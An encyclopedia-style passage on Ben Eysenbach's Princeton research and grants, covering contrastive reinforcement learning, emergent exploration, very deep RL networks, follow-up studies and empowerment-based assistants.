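Eysenbach has continued to publish with both of his doctoral advisers, Salakhutdinov and Levine. He and Zheng published two papers with Salakhutdinov at ICLR in 2024, both extending the contrastive RL of Eysenbach's doctorate. One brought temporal-difference learning back into the method, and the other looked for ways to make it stable enough for robots that learn from existing data. These are the most recent papers with Salakhutdinov on Zheng's publication list, while those with Levine continue into 2026. The papers with Levine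 cover a wider range of topics, including benchmarks, learning from large fixed datasets and models that predict which states an agent will visit.

Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley studies how AI systems interact with people. In 2024, she, Levine, Myers, Zheng and Eysenbach showed how to turn contrastive estimates into a proper measure of how far apart two states are in time, so that a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct distance. Ordinary learned estimates can break this rule, which causes problems for methods that use them to plan routes, such as the 2019 graph search. A later project with Dragan and Levine trains AI agents based on language models to increase the empowerment of the person they are helping, meaning how much influence that person's actions have over what happens next.

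At Princeton, Eysenbach has moved closer to studying human and animal minds. He and the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw received a Princeton AI Lab grant in January 2025 to study whether brains "perceive, act, and plan using temporal contrast". They hypothesize that brains might learn roughly as contrastive RL does, by distinguishing what came next from what didn't. They also worked with Eva Yi Xie on successor representations, which describe a state by the states that tend to follow it. In a workshop paper led by Xie, they report that compressed versions of these representations generalize in a humanlike way.

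Eysenbach studies exploration with Griffiths, a cognitive scientist. Liu had found that an agent given one distant goal and no reward for exploring will still explore. In a paper for ICLR 2026, Bastankhah, Liu, Dilip Arumugam, Griffiths and Eysenbach investigated why. Eysenbach also helped organize the NeurIPS 2025 workshop Data on the Brain & Mind, as did Xie, Ji, Myers and Bastankhah.

### Honors and grants

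Eysenbach reported the Princeton AI Lab, NVIDIA and Google grants in the news log on his website, without amounts.

| Date | Giver | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 and March 2026 | Princeton's engineering school | None stated | Commendations for teaching the graduate seminar |
| January 2025 | Princeton AI Lab | Not stated | Whether brains use temporal contrast, with Daw |
| July 2025 | National Science Foundation (CAREER) | $598,210 over five years | Learning skills without supervision |
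| October 2025 | NVIDIA | GPUs, value not stated | Generative models that learn "via Discovery, not Data" |
| January 2026 | Google | Not stated | RL for tasks whose results are hard to check |
| By February 2026 | Princeton's engineering school (Alfred Rheinstein Faculty Award) | $50,000 | Research support for a junior professor |
| February 2026 | Sloan Foundation | $75,000 over two years | Flexible research support |
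| April 2026 | Princeton's engineering students | None stated | Excellence in Teaching Award for the introductory course |
| July 2026 | Tianaderrah Foundation, through Princeton's engineering school | Not stated | Generative models for assembly, with Gautam Reddy |

Eysenbach's largest grant with a published sum is the CAREER award, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) gives to junior faculty. He reported it on July 15, 2025. Princeton's computer science department mentioned it in February 2026 and announced it on April 7 in *Ben Eysenbach receives NSF CAREER award* (2026). The engineering school's announcement covered the CAREER awards of the past year.

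According to NSF's *CAREER* record for award 2441665, the grant runs from September 2025 to August 2030 and has an estimated total of $598,210. NSF pays this type of grant in installments, and by June 2026 it had committed $476,440, about four-fifths of the total. The minimum for a CAREER award is $400,000.

A robot arm that gets feedback only after trying to assemble a house can't easily identify which of hundreds of small steps went wrong. Eysenbach's project would have the agent first discover small skills, such as stacking or sorting blocks, by experimenting, and then combine them. The NSF abstract lists three aims. The first is a single theory covering existing methods, based on the observation that self-supervised learning, generative AI and RL can all be expressed in terms of probability and information. The second is an algorithm that learns an "exponentially large repertoire of skills"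 by arranging them in a hierarchy. The third is to use those skills to improve planning, exploration and robustness, and to give people new ways of telling an agent what to do.

The second aim is ambitious because, according to his earlier theory, maximizing mutual information yields at most as many distinct skills as there are states. A hierarchy can produce many codes, with ten yes-or-no choices giving 1,024 combinations, but codes that lead to the same behavior don't add skills. However, the number of states also grows exponentially with the number of objects. Twenty blocks that can each be in one of two places have 1,048,576 arrangements. The limit therefore allows a very large repertoire, though it doesn't show that an algorithm can find one.

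The grant also pays for faster simulators, intended to cut learning times from hours to minutes, and for interactive notebooks for teaching RL across the United States.

The Google grant concerns "hard-to-verify domains". A computer can check the answer to an arithmetic problem and use the result as a reward, but it can't as easily judge whether an essay is good. Eysenbach plans to approach such tasks through empowerment and skills.

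Eysenbach was one of seven Princeton faculty members to receive a Sloan Fellowship in 2026. Schwarz (2026) explains in *Ben Eysenbach, expert in reinforcement learning, awarded 2026 Sloan Fellowship* that fellow scientists nominate candidates and an independent panel chooses among them. He already held the Rheinstein award, which is internal to Princeton. Six assistant professors received junior faculty awards in the same round. In the announcement by Princeton Computer Science, department chair Szymon Rusinkiewicz called Eysenbach "a star in the making" and credited him with well over a dozen papers at leading conferences since 2023.

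His newest grant moves his research closer to the scientific applications listed on his hiring page. In July 2026 he and Reddy, an assistant professor of physics at Princeton, received funding for "Towards generative models for assembly and self-assembly". In self-assembly, parts arrange themselves into a structure on their own, as molecules do when they form a crystal. Princeton Engineering's *Innovation grants could help build a moon base, block food-borne illness* (2026) lists the award as one of 21, which together are worth more than $3 million. The school uses these grants to start research in new directions, often before the researchers apply for larger grants elsewhere.

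## The Princeton group's research on learning without rewards

Contrastive RL still had trouble with distant goals when Eysenbach arrived at Princeton. People usually addressed this by adding easier goals along the way. For example, a chemist who wanted a particular molecule would list several simpler ones for the agent to make first. One of his group's first findings at Princeton was that the agent did better without this help.

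### One distant goal

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) changed contrastive RL only by having the agent always aim for the same hard goal when it collects experience, such as a state in which a block lies in the far bin. The policy still trains on many goals, because the algorithm learns from whatever states the agent reaches. The researchers supply no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals.

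The researchers expected this to work badly. Until the agent has reached the goal, the critic's scores for that goal are meaningless as predictions, and the algorithm includes no instruction to explore. They tested it on four simulated tasks. In three, a robot arm had to put a block in a bin, a lid on a box or a peg in a hole. In the fourth, a moving point had to get through a spiral maze. An agent acting at random never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or 400,000 attempts at the maze. The single-goal agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 11,724 in the maze and 15,895 with the peg.

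Long before its first success, the arm had learned to move its hand around, then to push the object, then to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as punching the lid to flip it over. Runs that differed only in their random seed produced different solutions. In one, the arm pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across. In another, it picked the block up and gently dropped it.

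On all four tasks, this agent succeeded much more often than one that practiced on a human-chosen mix of easy, medium and hard goals. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm, rarely reached the goal, even with a hand-written reward for progress. The approach depends on having a sensible goal. When Liu and colleagues gave the agent an unreachable goal in a maze, it headed toward that goal and got stuck, leaving many states unexplored.

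### Why the agent explores

Liu and colleagues could not explain their result, but their experiments suggested that the critic's structure played a part. The critic normally compares two separate representations, φ(s, a) and ψ(g). When the researchers replaced these with a single network that took the state, action and goal together, the agent no longer explored effectively.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, started from that clue. Suppose training has made φ(s, a) equal to the average of ψ over the states that tend to follow. Then

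φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = average of ψ(s_f)·ψ(g) over future states s_f

The policy maximizes the left-hand side. The right-hand side is, up to a constant factor, an expected discounted reward, where the reward for each state is its similarity to the goal in the agent's representation. So the agent maximizes a reward that nobody wrote. It heads for states that its representation treats as similar to the goal, whether or not they are close to the goal.

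Before training, all states have nearly the same representation, so they all resemble the goal. Contrastive training then teaches the agent to tell the visited states apart. What these states share with the goal doesn't help distinguish them, and because the representations have a fixed length, training replaces the shared part with differences. The visited states become less similar to the goal, which makes unvisited states more attractive by comparison. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal appears as a positive example for the states along the path. Their similarity to the goal rises, and the agent can find its way back. Bastankhah and colleagues proved that similarity falls before the first success under idealized conditions, including a fixed representation of the goal, but they showed the later rise only in experiments.

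They also tested the explanation on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three locations, using a lookup table of vectors, one for each state, instead of a neural network. The agent still explored, and the states it visited most became less similar to the goal before its first success and more similar afterward. When the researchers replaced the vectors with a separate number for every pair of state and goal, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The exploration therefore seems to come from describing many states with a few shared dimensions. Neural networks help further, because when one state becomes less similar to the goal, its neighbors do too.

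The most direct evidence came from changing the representations. In a maze of four rooms, the researchers gave one patch of floor the goal's representation, and the agent often detoured to that patch even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave an entire room the opposite representation, −ψ(g), the agent avoided the room and found another route. This technique could keep a robot out of a dangerous area, though the experiments are preliminary and someone has to know which area is dangerous. There is also no guarantee yet of how much experience the agent needs, and in the worst case it would have to rule out every state.

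An agent with no goal needs a different signal. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, a project that Eysenbach co-advised with Glen Berseth of Mila, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) reward the agent when φ(s, a) is far from the representation of a state that followed. The reward is therefore high where the contrastive model predicts the future poorly. The agent does not get stuck watching a television that shows random noise, as agents that seek surprise can, because noise doesn't help the model work out which future belongs to which action. Mohamed and colleagues report that it reached more of the available states than earlier methods in mazes, object manipulation and an open-world game.

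### A faster simulator

*Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) introduced JaxGCRL, which runs the simulator and the training on the same GPU and stores the experience there too. It trained a simulated four-legged ant robot up to 22 times faster than the 2022 contrastive RL code.

The software came with eight test environments. Contrastive RL did best in most of them but still scored low in the hardest, including one with a humanoid body. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also found that wider and deeper networks generally did better, but that adding layers to the widest ones made no difference. Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a standard range, let the largest network keep improving after it would otherwise have leveled off.

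### A thousand layers

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used much deeper networks. The project grew out of undergraduate research seminars at Princeton, according to the notes for Latent Space's *[NeurIPS Best Paper] 1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, a podcast interview with the team. Eysenbach supervised the project, and the paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025.

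Networks for language and images can have hundreds of layers, but those for RL usually had two to five. In *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, d'Oleire Uquillas explains that an agent may take thousands of actions before it gets any informative feedback, which is very little information for adjusting a large number of weights. Most earlier attempts at deeper RL networks had brought no real improvement, and some had made performance worse. Contrastive RL gets more information from the same experience because it also learns from failed attempts.

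That was not enough by itself. The team's first doubling of depth made performance worse, according to Latent Space. When they doubled it again and added residual connections and layer normalization, performance in one environment shot up. A residual connection adds a block's output to its input:

h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)

Here h_i is the input to block i, and F_i is the change the block learns to make. A block can leave its input almost unchanged when changing it wouldn't help, and the training signal has a direct path back to the early layers. Each block contained four layers, each followed by layer normalization and a smooth activation function called Swish. Removing the normalization or replacing Swish with the more common ReLU made the deep networks perform significantly worse.

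Wang and colleagues measured how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. They deepened the policy and both of the critic's networks together.

| Task | Score, 4 layers | Score, 64 layers | Gain | Training hours, 4 and 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: bin picking, hard | 38 | 219 | 5.7× | 18.4 and 29.6 |
| Arm: pushing, easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5× | 10.0 and 19.5 |
| Arm: pushing, hard | 171 | 410 | 2.4× | 9.7 and 18.5 |
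| Ant: U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25× | 2.0 and 11.4 |
| Ant: U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63× | 9.5 and 46.4 |
| Ant: big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× | 2.1 and 11.7 |
| Ant: hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× | 5.1 and 24.0 |
| Humanoid: no maze | 12.6 | 649 | 52× | 1.5 and 11.0 |
| Humanoid: U-maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× | 8.7 and 46.7 |
| Humanoid: big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× | 12.5 and 50.3 |

The paper mainly cites gains of 2- to 50-fold, although the full range is wider. One gain was 1,051-fold, but it is the least informative because the agent went from almost never being near the goal to being there 6% of the time. The humanoid without a maze made a more impressive gain, from about 1% of the time to 65%.

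Performance often jumped at a particular number of layers, which Wang and colleagues call the critical depth. It was 8 layers for the ant's big maze and 64 for the humanoid's U-maze. The jumps came with new behavior. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself toward the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. In the U-maze, where a wall stands in the way, the 64-layer humanoid struggled and fell. At 256 layers, it learned to fold forward and vault over the wall. The target state specifies only where the agent should end up, so nothing in its training penalized this shortcut.

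In all three environments where the researchers compared depth with width, going from 4 layers to 8 also worked better than making the 4-layer network up to eight times as wide. Doubling the depth adds fewer weights too, since it roughly doubles their number, whereas doubling the width roughly quadruples it.

Deeper networks might do better because they explore more or because they can represent more complicated behavior. To separate the two, the team had one network collect experience and used it to train two others, one deep and one shallow, that collected none themselves. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow. The improvement therefore depended on both the data and the learner's capacity. Deeper critics also represented the mazes better. A 4-layer critic gave high scores to places that were close to the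 goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while a 64-layer critic's scores followed the corridor.

### Where depth did not help

Deeper networks took much longer to train, from 3.2 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024 in a separate timing on the humanoid's U-maze. In the 1,024-layer setup, the policy had only 512 layers, because training became unstable at the full depth. Performance in the U-maze was still rising at this size, but Wang, Javali and colleagues report on the project page for *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* that it leveled off in the humanoid's big maze.

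The deep version of contrastive RL outperformed every other method tested on eight of the ten tasks. On the two humanoid mazes, SAC learned faster, and the deep networks eventually matched it. SAC and TD3, another standard algorithm, gained nothing from going beyond 4 layers and sometimes got worse. Both use temporal-difference learning, so the result may reflect the training objective as much as depth.

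Adding depth failed more clearly on fixed datasets, where going from 4 to 64 layers made contrastive RL drastically worse in two of three tests and slightly better in the third. All of the work was in simulation. The agents also practiced on a range of goals, some easier than the final one, so it is unclear whether depth helps as much with a single hard goal.

### Tests in 2026

Two papers that Eysenbach did not co-write have since tested contrastive RL. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) confirm that depth helps but dispute that the method has to be contrastive. Their critic estimates how likely the agent is to reach the goal at each future step, given that it has not done so yet. A humanoid trained on this alone lunged at the target and fell over, so the researchers redefined success as staying at the goal for several consecutive steps.

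Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues' method, with up to 32 layers, beat contrastive RL with up to 64 layers in 7 of 12 environments. In an ant maze four times the usual size, it succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 30% for contrastive RL. They attribute this to the contrastive objective, which they say spreads representations out evenly and so pushes apart states that should stay close together. Contrastive RL remained better on the harder pushing task. It also has a practical advantage, because training the newer method's critic requires someone to specify how close counts as reaching the goal.

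*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) combined the contrastive critic with PPO, a popular algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience. The combined method significantly outperformed earlier contrastive methods on 14 of 18 tasks, including team games and puzzles with a fixed set of moves. It also matched or beat ordinary PPO with hand-written rewards on 12 of the 18. But on the three JaxGCRL tasks, the older contrastive method did better, with a normalized score of 0.92 against 0.81.

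Eysenbach's own latest revision changes the critic's input. *Three Steps at a Time*, by Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), including Eysenbach and Bortkiewicz, has the critic score three consecutive actions at once, because a single action reveals little about where an agent is heading. Success rates rose by an average of 93.1% over 11 environments in which the agent collected its own data, and by 31.7% over 18 fixed datasets. The gains on fixed data came mostly from noisy recordings. On a set of puzzle tasks, average success rose from 9% to 34% with noisy data but stayed at about 29% with clean data.

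These results also qualify the importance of depth. In the ant's hardest maze, a 2-layer network that scored three actions at a time matched a 16-layer network that scored one. Performance did not keep improving with longer sequences. In one test, a critic given 30 actions was the best at identifying which future followed them, but the agent almost never succeeded because its policy had to learn to produce 30 actions at a time.

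### Helping people without guessing their goals

An assistant often has to help someone without knowing their goal. The usual approach is to infer the goal from the person's behavior. *AvE* (2020), which predates Eysenbach's work on the subject, instead proposed giving the person more control over their surroundings.

Empowerment puts a number on that control. It is the mutual information between the person's action, a_H, and a later state, s⁺, given the current state s. In other words, it is the average of

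log [p(s⁺|s, a_H) / p(s⁺|s)]

Suppose someone presses one of two switches, choosing each equally often. If each switch turns on a different lamp, the action determines the outcome, and empowerment is 1 bit. If neither switch works, empowerment is 0. An assistant that repairs the wiring raises empowerment without knowing which lamp the person wants. The empowerment formula contains the kind of ratio that a contrastive critic learns to estimate, which connects this work to the rest of Eysenbach's research.

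*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect an assistant trained to increase a person's empowerment to help that person. Over a long enough horizon, the assistant's empowerment objective is a lower bound on the square of the person's expected reward, where the reward includes a bonus for acting randomly. Raising empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for how well the person does. The proof assumes every possible reward function is equally likely, so the guarantee applies to the average over everything the person might want, including things almost nobody wants, and not to any particular aim.

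*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), by Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers, Jens Tuyls, Levine, Anca Dragan and Eysenbach, applies the idea to coding assistants. When the next few lines of a program are predictable, writing them by hand gives the programmer little added control. The method, Empower, trains the assistant to write those lines and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. The researchers trained the assistant on 4,138 examples built from Python programs submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest site, without needing people to rate its suggestions.

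The team tested the assistants with a language model playing the programmer. This simulated programmer solved 17.8% of the problems on the first try with an assistant based on Qwen3-8B, 17.6% with one based on Llama 3.1 8B and 17.0% with one based on Qwen3-14B. On this measure, Empower outperformed all the alternatives tested. A test with a simulated programmer can't show whether real programmers feel more in control.

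A more basic objection is that increasing one person's control may reduce another's. If two people share a heater and an assistant gives one of them the only remote, her empowerment rises and his falls to zero, but an objective that measures only hers would show only a gain. Adding their scores would count his loss, but somebody would still have to decide how much each person's control matters. The 2024 theorem doesn't settle this, because it concerns one person's reward. The coding assistant mostly avoids the problem because it helps a single programmer with a single program, but the problem would be unavoidable for an assistant in a shared home or office.

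### Public record on AI safety

The Hertz Foundation's profile of Eysenbach mentions a plan to design safe learning algorithms. His papers treat safety as a technical matter; examples include the reversible actions in "Leave No Trace" and the room that an agent learned to avoid. In their ethics statement, Bastankhah and colleagues wrote that their exploration research raised no immediate ethical concerns, but that people could in principle misuse similar techniques. A search found no interview, talk or signed statement in which Eysenbach takes a position on AI risk or governance.
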